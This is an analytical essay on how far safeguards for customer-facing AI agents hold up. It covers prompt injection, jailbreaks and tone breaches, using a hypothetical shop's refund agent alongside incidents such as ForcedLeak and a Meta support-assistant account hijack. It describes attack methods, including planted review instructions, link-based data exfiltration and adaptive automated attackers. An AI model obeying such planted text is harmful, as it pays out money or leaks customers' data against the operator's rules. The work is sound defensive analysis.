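# Are prompt-injection, jailbreak and tone safeguards for customer-facing AI agents production-grade, and what evidence would show it?

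## The agent, its attackers and the three safeguards

A customer-facing AI agent is a program that uses a language model to handle requests from a company's customers. It can answer questions about orders and, where the company allows it, issue refunds or send emails. The company that runs the agent (the operator) often rents the model from another company (the developer) and adds its own instructions and safeguards. Some safeguards address prompt injection, in which text the agent reads overrides the operator's instructions. Others address jailbreaks, in which a user gets the agent to do something its developer or operator forbids. Tone safeguards keep the agent's manner within the operator's rules, which may prohibit flattery and empty promises as well as insults. Companies call such safeguards "production-grade" to mean that they are ready for real customers. Whether they are ready depends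 on what each one has to withstand, which in turn depends on how the agent works.

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day. Before launch, the shop's engineers wrote 200 test cases by hand and ran the agent through them once. The agent passed every case, and the shop now calls its safeguards production-grade.

### How the agent handles one message

A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's program gives the model an input that starts with the shop's instructions, known as the system message, followed by the customer's message. Customers do not normally see the system message. In it, the shop instructs the model to be polite, to refund only within 30 days of delivery, and to pass any refund above 100 euros to a colleague. These limits exist only in the instructions, and no code enforces them.

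The model then produces text. If the text has the form of a tool call, the program runs the tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes a loop in which the tool's result joins the conversation as a new message and the model runs again, until the model ends its turn. The shop's agent has tools to look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. For the kettle, it looks up the order and gets back a date, a price and notes from the warehouse. It may also fetch reviews of the kettle to see whether other buyers had the same trouble, and open the attachment the customer emailed as proof. Then it issues the refund and emails a confirmation.

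By now the input contains text by the shop's engineers, the customer, a warehouse worker and several people who reviewed a kettle. They differ greatly in how much right they have to direct the agent.

### One stream of text

The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Markers show where the system message ends and where the customer's message or a tool result begins. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model processes all of it in the same way to predict the next token.

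*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older weakness of websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a careless site pastes them into its own query. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no separate slot for data, so David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection.

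Role markers could in principle substitute for the missing slot. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well they do so. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because only the marker varied, the classifiers could not learn from style. Yet when text that sounded like a user's message was under a tool marker, they mostly classified it as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through planted text, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so the result may not carry over unchanged to whatever commercial model the shop rents. Still, it offers a plausible explanation of why labelling a review as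 a review does not make it harmless.

The agent's tools make prompt injection a business risk. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own on their behalf. The kettle's buyer cannot issue a refund, but might trick the agent into issuing one. It is therefore prudent to assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do whatever the tools allow, which for the shop means paying out money and sending mail in its name.

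### Ranking the instructions

If a model's design cannot separate instructions from data, developers can still train it to rank instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes ranking the system message above the user's message, and the user's message above web pages and other tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction when it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but if the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, which works against the operator, it should ignore the demand, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

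The *Model Spec* ranks instructions more finely. Root rules come first, then system, developer and user instructions, then guidelines that context alone can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority. The shop counts as a "developer" here because it builds on OpenAI's interface. The number of levels is a design choice. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, and treats violations at the top as inherently more severe than violations at the bottom.

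A trained ranking is a tendency of the model, though, and doesn't give the guarantee that a parameterised query does. A warehouse note approving a replacement and a stranger's remark about kettles both reach the agent as tool results, and by default neither has any authority. The agent is useless if it ignores the note, and OpenAI does let a higher-ranked instruction delegate authority to such material. But the shop then has to decide which fields get that authority, and anyone who can write to one of them gains some influence over the shop's spending.

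### Who attacks, who is harmed, which rule breaks

Direct prompt injection is text the user types to override the operator's instructions to the agent. Indirect prompt injection consists of instructions a third party plants in material the agent reads, such as an email, a review or a web page. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make the model produce content or take actions that its developer or operator forbids. A tone breach is a reply whose manner breaks the operator's rules, whatever caused it.

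| | Who attacks | Who is harmed | Which rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The customer | Mainly the shop | The operator's instructions outrank the customer's |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who may never talk to the agent | The customer, the shop or both | Retrieved material has no authority |
| Jailbreak | The customer | The shop, or outsiders if the content is dangerous | A ban by the developer or operator on certain content or actions |
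| Tone breach | Nobody need attack | The customer, then the shop's reputation | The operator's rules on manner |

One message can be both a direct injection and a jailbreak, because the first term describes a method and the second a goal. Other sources define the terms differently. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argued in a March 2024 post that it differs from jailbreaking. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters inside a model and "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that combine trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. The security project OWASP groups the two together in its list of the main risks of language-model applications. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while another edition of the entry, *LLM01*, gives "jailbreaking" as another name for direct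 injection.

The dispute over terms matters to anyone buying protection. Willison warns that a vendor may train a detector on jailbreaks and sell it as a "prompt injection" detector. Such a detector may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through a request for an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. The second request contains nothing offensive, and whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the application can do.

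### Three awkward cases

Suppose the shop's agent refunds a 60-euro kettle three months after delivery. The customer may have typed a message that posed as a notice from the shop's management lifting the 30-day limit. That is direct injection, and also a jailbreak, since the operator forbids the refund. He may instead have known the rule and argued and pleaded until the agent gave way, without posing as anyone else. That is also a jailbreak in the sense used here, but a detector that looks for forged instructions would miss it. He may have lied about the delivery date, which is ordinary fraud and might have worked on a human clerk. Or he may have asked in good faith, unaware of the limit, and the agent miscounted the days. OpenAI would class that as an execution error, and there is no attacker. The shop's accounts would show the same 60-euro refund in all four cases. A test suite for unauthorised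 refunds has to cover all of them, because blocking forged notices is no evidence that the agent can resist pleading.

A stranger can post a review that praises a kettle and includes a line telling the agent to send order details to an outside address. The likely victim is an innocent customer who asks the agent about the kettle a week later. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition on attacks of this kind. In scenarios with tool-using agents, some of them in e-commerce, the planted text appeared in fields such as "review" and "message" in the tool results. The organisers kept each harmful action close to the agent's task. For instance, competitors had to make an email-sorting agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's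 final reply also gave the user no sign of it. Competitors could read the conversation beforehand and knew the exact action they had to trigger, advantages that a hostile reviewer would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and make no claim about how often such attacks happen.

The definitions are harder to apply when the customer herself plants the instructions, for example in an attachment she sends as proof of damage. She is the user, but the instructions arrive the way a third party's would, rather than being typed into the chat. It makes most sense to group this with indirect injection, because a safeguard that screens only the chat window will miss it.

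They are even harder to apply when nobody is hostile. In June 2024 Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from his own software's documentation. When somebody asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The documentation included an example in which a user asks a model to play a gerbil. The chatbot's search function always returned the closest passage, however remote, so it supplied this example and the model followed it as an instruction. Willison called it an accidental indirect prompt injection. The mechanism is the same as in the poisoned review, but whoever wrote the text meant no harm and only the bot's manner was affected, which in the shop's terms is a tone breach.

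An agent can also reply badly when nobody has provoked or attacked it. A customer asks where her parcel is, the order notes contain nothing unusual, and the agent replies sarcastically. Or it replies charmingly but promises delivery by Friday, which the shop cannot guarantee. A filter on incoming text could not catch either reply, because the incoming text is harmless.

Under the *Model Spec*'s defaults, a customer who provokes a shop's agent into swearing has broken no rule. Avoiding swear words is only a guideline, and a user can override it implicitly, for example by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. A shop that doesn't want its agent to swear has to say so in its own instructions, which outrank the customer's. After that, a customer who gets the agent to swear has carried out a jailbreak, and the reply is also a tone breach. Willison calls the usual harm a "screenshot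 attack", in which somebody gets a model to produce something embarrassing and publishes a screenshot of it.

### How exposure differs, and how testers count

The three safeguards therefore fail under different conditions. An injection needs a hostile text. A single planted review can reach every customer who asks about that kettle, long after the attacker posted it. A jailbreak needs a hostile user. The immediate damage stays in that user's conversations, but he can come back as often as he likes and tell others what worked. A tone breach needs neither, so it can happen in any of the 10,000 daily conversations. If the agent were rude in one conversation out of 2,000, it would be rude to five customers a day.

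Testers report resistance to injections and jailbreaks as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of either attacks or scenarios in which the attacker reached the goal. If attackers try each of ten scenarios 100 times and succeed once in each, the ASR is 1% by attempt and 100% by scenario. Dziemian and colleagues divide 8,648 successes by 271,588 attempts, which gives about 3.2% across all models. Dividing by the 67,634 attacks that competitors chose to submit for judging would give about 12.8%. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of an automated attacker, reports the share of test instances in which at least one attack succeeds and plots it against the number of queries.

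The query budget is the number of times an attacker may try the system before the test ends. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that sees how the defended system responds and revises the attack accordingly. In one *GPT-Red* experiment, an attacking model either made independent attempts or refined its attack after each response. With the same query budget, refinement broke more instances, and the gap widened as the budget grew. In the shop's 200 cases, each attack got a single try, and nobody rewrote a case after the agent refused it.

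## What “production-grade” can mean for a safeguard

"Production-grade" has no fixed meaning for these safeguards beyond being ready for the live system that customers use, so a company that uses the term has to define it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI and Google don't define it in the guidance on prompt injection discussed below. David C ties his advice to ETSI TS 104 223, a standard on baseline security for AI systems, but he lists steps that reduce the risk and gives no score at which a safeguard counts as ready.

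The shop might use "production-grade" to mean that its safeguards stop every attack. One refund to a customer who posed as the management would disprove that claim. It might mean that failures stay below a stated rate, say one conversation in 2,000. A single bad refund would then prove little, and checking the claim would require counting failures over a great many conversations. Or it might mean that the worst loss stays within an amount the shop has decided it can afford. Customers could then fool the agent quite often without disproving the claim, provided its tools can't do much damage, so most of the evidence would be in the code around the model.

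An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose one in ten attacks on an agent succeeds, but the agent can pay out no more than 20 euros a day. It doesn't stop every attack and its failure rate is poor, yet the shop can easily bear the loss. Another agent might have an excellent failure rate, with no mistakes in a million conversations, but if it has the power to empty the shop's bank account, a single mistake could ruin the shop.

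### Whether anyone can stop every attack

The organisations that work on prompt injection do not claim to stop it completely. David C tells security teams to treat it as a residual risk that no product can remove, and to beware of vendors who claim otherwise. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, likens prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) says that no model is completely immune and that the aim is to make attacks harder and costlier. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that prompt injection is not a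 problem one can solve and move on from.

OpenAI and Google sell agents, so they have little reason to exaggerate the weakness. But a seller who says that nobody can solve the problem also lowers the standard customers will expect. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams for this reason. People can learn to recognise a scam, but it is up to the developer to fix an agent. Equating the two suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

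Willison (2025) argues that a defence which works 99% of the time is not good enough. Parameterised queries, correctly applied, stop SQL injection every time, and if someone reports a mistake in how he applied them, he can fix it and be fully protected again. If they worked only 99% of the time, he says, nothing that relies on a relational database would be safe. The comparison is strongest on repair, because a faulty query sits at a known place in the code and fixing it shuts out every attacker at once. Developers can't do the same for the 1% of attacks that get past a trained model, because nobody has a list of their wordings.

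In 2026 Willison has written more about consequences. In June he discussed a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant, and all of them failed. He accepted that developers' training against injection seems to be working, but said the failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He would still not recommend a production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. In August he wanted more independent confirmation of a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attacks on its coding agent succeeded. His advice for production thus depends on how much damage a successful attack could do as well as on how often attacks succeed.

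### The argument against readiness

These positions provide the premises for an argument that no customer-facing agent is ready for production. The agent must read text that attackers control. A production security control must withstand an adaptive attacker with enough attempts, and no present defence does. Therefore no present defence of such an agent is a production security control. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

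A support agent must read attackers' text in the chat, because it has to read customer messages and some customers are dishonest. The need is less clear for everything else the shop feeds in. For example, the agent can answer most questions about a kettle from the manufacturer's description, without opening reviews that anyone can post. Where it does need a stranger's text, the shop can limit what the agent may do after reading it. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent that has just opened a customer's attachment could look up only that customer's orders. Reading attackers' text is then less dangerous than it first seems, because a dishonest customer can do only what they could do anyway, plus whatever extra the shop lets them do through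 the agent, such as grant refunds.

The claim that no present defence withstands an adaptive attacker given enough attempts is harder to judge. No finite test can refute it, because message 6,001 might work after 6,000 failures. Testers can only find out whether attackers succeed within a given query budget and what resources they need. Google DeepMind found that defences which had done well against fixed attacks became much less effective once the attacks were adapted to them. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, can break nearly every model it attacks, up to and including GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.6 resists it far better.

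If "defence" includes deterministic controls, meaning rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model, the premise is false for the actions those rules cover. If a refund tool rejects every amount above 100 euros, an attacker can't get more than that in one refund, even by persuading the agent to try. Such rules can have holes. Willison describes a rule in Anthropic's chat assistant that was meant to keep attackers from smuggling out private data in invented web addresses. It limited the assistant to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but Ayush Paul discovered that the assistant could also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with links for the letters of the alphabet, and the assistant spelled out its user's name by following them one by one. Anthropic then removed the ability to follow such links. This closed the route however an attack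 was worded, and Willison values the same kind of repair in the case of SQL.

The weakest premise is that a production control must withstand unlimited attempts. Companies run spam filters and fraud checks in production although both make mistakes every day. These mistakes are tolerable partly because each one usually does little harm. An unwanted email wastes a few seconds, and a stolen card stops working at its limit or when the owner reports it. An attacker who retries may also lose the card, account or sending address that gave him away. A database open to SQL injection has neither protection, and one successful query can expose all of its contents. Willison's demand for complete protection is right where a single success is ruinous, but excessive where a success costs 60 euros and the attacker loses something with each attempt.

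An imperfect check may also be better than the one it replaces. Willison relays a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers, working with a coding agent, each received one clearly dangerous command to approve. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's automated check would have blocked 89% of the commands. Willison accepts that this is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that 11% still get through. These results support using the automated check while also limiting what an approved command can do.

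As built, the shop's agent is more like the exposed database than the spam filter. No code limits its refunds, and a customer whose attempt fails loses only the time it took to type a few sentences. In the email challenge, the defender bore much of the burden, spending $500 to process the 6,000 attempts, or about eight cents each. The shop could make retries harder, for example by letting only customers with a recent order reach the refund tool and by suspending accounts after several suspicious requests.

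An attacker who can rehearse elsewhere avoids much of that cost. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The system's minimum price of $0.50 held, but it was so low that it saved the operator almost nothing.

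### What failures have cost

Known failures differ widely in cost and in who caused them. One of the least expensive involved no attacker. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a flight that Jake Moffatt booked in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said that the airline did not allow this. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability* reports that Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and that the tribunal did not accept this argument.

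According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Reasonable care is a different test from any the shop might have had in mind, and a company could presumably pass it with a chatbot that sometimes errs. The tribunal awarded Moffatt only $650.88 in damages, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to every bereaved customer who asks. A refund limit in the code would not have prevented the liability, which arose from what the chatbot told the customer.

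A leak of customer data could cost far more. In July 2025 the security firm Noma reported a flaw it named ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 on the standard scale and describes how an attacker could steal customer records through indirect prompt injection. The attacker could put instructions for the agent in a web form that companies use to collect the details of prospective customers. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, lists the weaknesses that made this possible: poor validation of context, an overly permissive model, and a way to bypass the policy that restricts which outside addresses a page may contact.

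Salesforce enforced a list of trusted addresses and re-secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A patch of this kind keeps a tricked agent from sending the data it has found to an untrusted address. This limits the loss from a successful injection, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise a hostile form or reduce the number of successful injections.

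The largest of these cases was in 2026, and the attackers needed little skill. Meta launched an AI support assistant in March and announced that it was "rigorously testing" such systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the attacker uses a VPN to appear near the account owner's home town, requests a password reset and asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the code lets the attacker reset the password.

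Meta's filing with the attorney general of Maine dates the incident to 17 April, and Meta identified the flaw on 31 May. The company counted 20,225 accounts, which may be too many because, as SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* notes, rightful owners may have made some of the resets. The hackers said the short usernames they had taken would resell for more than half a million dollars, and that the method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication.

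Meta says the tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code, which did not check that the email address belonged to the account. Willison thinks the attack barely counts as prompt injection, and he advises against letting a support bot hand over an account in one step. A working check in ordinary code would have stopped the method whatever the assistant did. Because the attackers asked directly for what they wanted, a test suite of forged notices and disguised commands could easily have missed the fault.

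### How many failures the shop can afford

If the shop chooses to promise a failure rate, it needs to justify the number. Let N be the number of conversations a day, L the average loss from one failure, and B the daily loss the shop accepts. The shop can then accept B/L failures a day, so its failure rate must not exceed B/(N × L).

Suppose the shop accepts losing 300 euros a day to wrongful refunds, and the average wrongful refund is 60 euros, the price of the kettle. It can then afford five a day. With 10,000 conversations a day, that is a rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Other kinds of failure need their own budgets because they cost different amounts. The shop and the figures below are invented.

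| Failure | Loss per failure | Accepted loss per day | Failures the shop can afford | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply, settled with a voucher | €10 | €100 | 10 a day | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrongful refund | €60 | €300 | 5 a day | 1 in 2,000 |
| Leak of a customer's order details | €5,000 | €100 | 1 in 50 days | 1 in 500,000 |

The acceptable rates for a rude reply and a leak differ by a factor of 500, so a single pass mark for all the safeguards makes no sense. The losses are the least certain part of the calculation. The shop can look up what it refunds, but 5,000 euros for a leak is a guess about complaints, legal costs and lost business. If the true figure were 50,000, the acceptable rate would fall to one in five million. The 60-euro estimate also holds only while wrongful refunds stay small. Because no code enforces the 100-euro limit, the agent could refund 3,000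 euros for a coffee machine and use up ten days' budget at once.

### When one success can be repeated

The calculation treats failures as random. That is reasonable for miscounted days and rude replies, but an attacker looks for failures and can reuse the ones they find.

An attacker may not need long to find an attack that works. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. At two minutes each, 300 attempts take one person ten hours, and an attacker who learns from the agent's refusals will usually need fewer.

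On an ordinary day, 10 of the shop's 10,000 conversations are hostile, and 20% of those succeed, causing two wrongful refunds. Honest errors in the other 9,990 conversations cause three more, bringing the total to five, exactly what the shop can afford. Then one of the hostile customers finds a message that works half the time and posts it in a group chat. That success rate is plausible, since OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time in testing. If 1,000 extra people a day try the message, the shop pays out 500 more wrongful refunds a day, worth 30,000 euros, which is a hundred times its budget.

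The agent is the same, but the earlier rate of one in 2,000 also depended on who was talking to it, and different people have now arrived. Months of quiet operation would have given no warning of this. Willison quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who observes that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. On Instagram, the first unauthorised access may have come six weeks before 31 May, when, according to Krebs on Security, word of the method began to spread through several Telegram channels.

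OpenAI compares an agent to a support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker occasionally, so other systems limit how much he can refund and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls a person in the job would have. This is sound advice, but an agent probably needs tighter limits than a person because it is more vulnerable to repeated attempts. It has the same weaknesses in every conversation and, unless the shop gives it a memory, can't recognize a story it has heard before. With human staff, a lie that works on one clerk may fail on the next, and a clerk who hears the same story for the tenth time in a morning may become suspicious.

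Suppose the shop writes its limits into the refund tool. The tool pays only for orders delivered in the last 30 days, only once per order and never more than the price paid. These rules are enough to defeat a message that claims to lift the 30-day limit. To limit losses from attacks that stay within the rules, such as false claims of damage, the shop also caps the daily total. If honest refunds normally come to 12,000 euros a day, it might stop automatic payments at 15,000 and send further requests to an employee. On a normal day, fraud can then add at most 3,000 euros. This is a tenth of the loss without the cap, though still ten times the budget. Once the cap is reached, honest customers also have to wait for an employee.

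The total loss also depends on how long the fraud lasts. At 3,000 euros a day, fraud lasting the 44 days between the two dates in the Instagram case would cost the shop 132,000 euros. If reaching the limit alerts someone who stops the fraud the same evening, the shop loses 3,000 euros. David C recommends logging the agent's tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and their failed calls can reveal them early.

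Limits of this kind work best on money, because a shop can calculate a maximum daily loss on refunds and enforce it. Data is harder to protect this way. The shop cannot recall order details once a stranger has them, though it can restrict the agent to emailing only the address on the customer's account, much as Salesforce restricted where its agents could send data. Free text is harder still, because no payment limit keeps the agent from insulting a customer or promising her a discount that doesn't exist, and after Moffatt the shop may have to honour the promise. The shop can only estimate how often such failures will happen, and the estimate holds only while customers behave as they did when it was made.

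## The defences and what each can promise

The shop can defend its agent at several points between a customer's message and a refund. It can word the agent's instructions more carefully, use a model whose developer has trained it to resist attacks, screen inputs and outputs, restrict the agent's tools in code, or have an employee approve certain actions. Some of these measures make a successful attack less likely, while others rule out a particular outcome whatever the model does. Only the second kind lets the shop promise that an outcome will never happen.

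### Instructions and delimiters

The easiest defence to add is more text in the system message. The shop can tell the model to keep to the 30-day limit whatever a customer claims. It can also mark the start and end of each review with delimiters and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. A "sandwich" repeats the rules after the outside text. All of these depend on the model following the shop's instructions over other text, and an injection tries to make it do the opposite.

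*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such wording lasts. The researchers gave a bot three invented secrets in its system message and tested nine configurations, from no defence to all defences combined. An attacking program wrote ten messages a round, read the replies, and rewrote its best attempts for the next round. The bot and the attacking program both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks.

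After 25 rounds, some of the defended bots had leaked fragments, but none had leaked everything. The researchers then let the attacks continue for up to 500 rounds. The bot with security rules in its system message broke in round 49, the one with delimiters in round 84, the one whose prompt ranked instructions by priority in round 247, and the one with the sandwich defence in round 277. Each figure seems to come from a single campaign, so the order may be partly luck. Many of the successful attacks were requests for help with a programming task that needed the original instructions as input, rather than direct requests for the secrets.

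Careful wording can therefore reduce casual misuse, and it costs almost nothing. The shop could honestly promise that most customers who try something obvious will fail, but it could not promise to stop a patient one.

### Training the model to resist

Some developers go further and train the model itself to rank instructions, as OpenAI does with its instruction hierarchy. Two research methods, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune a model on examples that contain injected instructions, teaching it to answer the legitimate request and ignore the rest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that other researchers optimised against these two methods. On one benchmark, attack success reached nearly 100% against StruQ and 88% against SecAlign, although the original reports had put it near zero. The researchers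 optimised the attacks using the model's internals, which a customer of the shop would not have.

Training helps against ordinary attacks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office and encounter text planted to divert them. With no other defence, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o and 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have had more of this training. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6 against its own automated attacker.

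Training supports a promise that one version of the model resisted a certain share of a specific set of attacks. That promise no longer holds when the developer replaces the model, which the shop doesn't control. But unlike the other defences in this section, training and instructions influence every sentence the agent writes. The others can block a bad reply or a bad refund, but they can't make the agent write a better reply.

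### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The shop could run one on each review before the agent reads it and another on each reply before the customer sees it. A detector is easy to add because the agent doesn't have to change, but an attacker can try to fool the detector too. Shi and colleagues tested three injection detectors on AgentDojo, including Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, and all three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. In Deep and colleagues' study, an input check combining fixed patterns and a Gemini classifier broke in round 39, sooner than any of the prompt wordings.

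The best-known jailbreak detectors are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which the company described in January 2025. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content it permits and forbids. For example, it may permit questions about household chemicals and forbid instructions for chemical weapons. A language model uses the list to generate a large set of example requests and replies, which Anthropic also translates and rewrites in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the chatbot's reply as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

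Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests. A later one raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. These results support a promise that the classifiers will make broad, detailed help with a few dangerous subjects hard to get.

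That is valuable to a developer worried about weapons, but it does little for the shop. A classifier can learn from examples to tell forbidden chemistry from permitted chemistry because the two look different. But a forbidden refund request can be word for word the same as a permitted one, because the delivery date in the database determines whether the refund is allowed. The shop needs a date comparison, which takes one line of ordinary code.

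### A filter for known secrets

One kind of output check did prevent leaks in Deep and colleagues' study. It ran in the application's code, outside the model, and blocked any reply that contained a piece of the system message. Bots with this filter leaked nothing in 500 rounds, whether it was their only defence or was combined with all the others. The researchers then ran both configurations three more times and report no leak in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the count for each configuration.

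The filter works because it searches each reply for strings the shop already knows, so it doesn't have to anticipate how an attacker will phrase the request. If the shop had put a staff discount code in the system message, it could promise that the exact code would never appear in a reply.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers scored leaks with nearly the same test that the filter applies. They searched each reply for the secrets, the bot's name, or seven consecutive words of the system message, so the filter removed almost anything the scoring could have counted. A reply that spelled out a secret letter by letter, or encoded it, would have passed the filter and been scored as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and advise keeping secrets out of the prompt.

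Most of the harm the shop worries about can't be listed in advance as strings, because a promise of delivery by Friday can be worded in many ways, and so can an insult. A list of swear words would miss a polite sneer, for example. Order details are known strings, but the same address is appropriate in a reply to its owner and a leak in a reply to anyone else, so a filter can handle them only if the program also checks who is logged in.

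The study also gives some support for combining weaker defences. With only the filter removed, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted some information, but none extracted a full secret. The worst scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counted 0.30. By contrast, every defence that relied on the model alone eventually leaked nearly everything.

### What false alarms cost

When a detector blocks a legitimate request, that is a false refusal, and at the shop's scale even a low error rate causes many of them. Suppose ten of the day's 10,000 conversations are attacks, and a detector catches nine of them but also raises a false alarm in 1% of honest conversations. The shop then gets about 100 false alarms that day and nine real ones.

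In general, if a share p of conversations are attacks, the detector catches a share s of them, and it raises a false alarm in a share f of the honest ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

In this example, about 8% of alarms are real attacks. Catching every attack instead of nine in ten would raise that share only to 9%, because it would not reduce the false alarms from the honest majority. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

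Whether the detector is worth having depends on what the shop does with an alarm. If the agent refuses the request, it turns away 100 honest customers a day. If a fifth of attacks end in a wrongful 60-euro refund, as assumed earlier, ten attacks a day cost the shop 120 euros, and the detector saves 108 euros of that. The shop loses more than it saves if each false refusal costs it more than about 1.08 euros in goodwill. If an employee instead spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, the 109 daily alarms take about nine hours to review, for the same saving of 108 euros.

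On a day when 1,000 extra people try an attack message shared in a group chat, most alarms would be real, and the detector could save thousands of euros, provided it recognises that message. Even a detector that catches 90% of different attacks will tend to flag either nearly all copies of a single attack or hardly any.

A better use of an alarm is to disable the refund tool for the rest of that conversation and let the agent keep answering questions. If honest refunds total 12,000 euros a day at 60 euros each, about 200 honest customers want one each day. At a 1% false-alarm rate, two of them would have to wait for an employee, instead of 100 customers getting a refusal. The real number would probably be higher than two, since people pleading for a refund sound more like attackers than people asking about a parcel do.

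### Deterministic controls on tools

Fixed limits in the refund tool are the simplest deterministic controls, but they don't check why the agent is issuing a refund. Suppose a stranger buys a 3,000-euro coffee machine, keeps it, and posts a kettle review containing an instruction to refund his order. If the agent follows that instruction, the refund tool would pay because the order is recent and the amount is right.

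To stop this, the program has to keep track of where the instruction came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) traces this idea to a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. It stores its results under names such as "summary 1", and the privileged model refers to them by name without seeing them.

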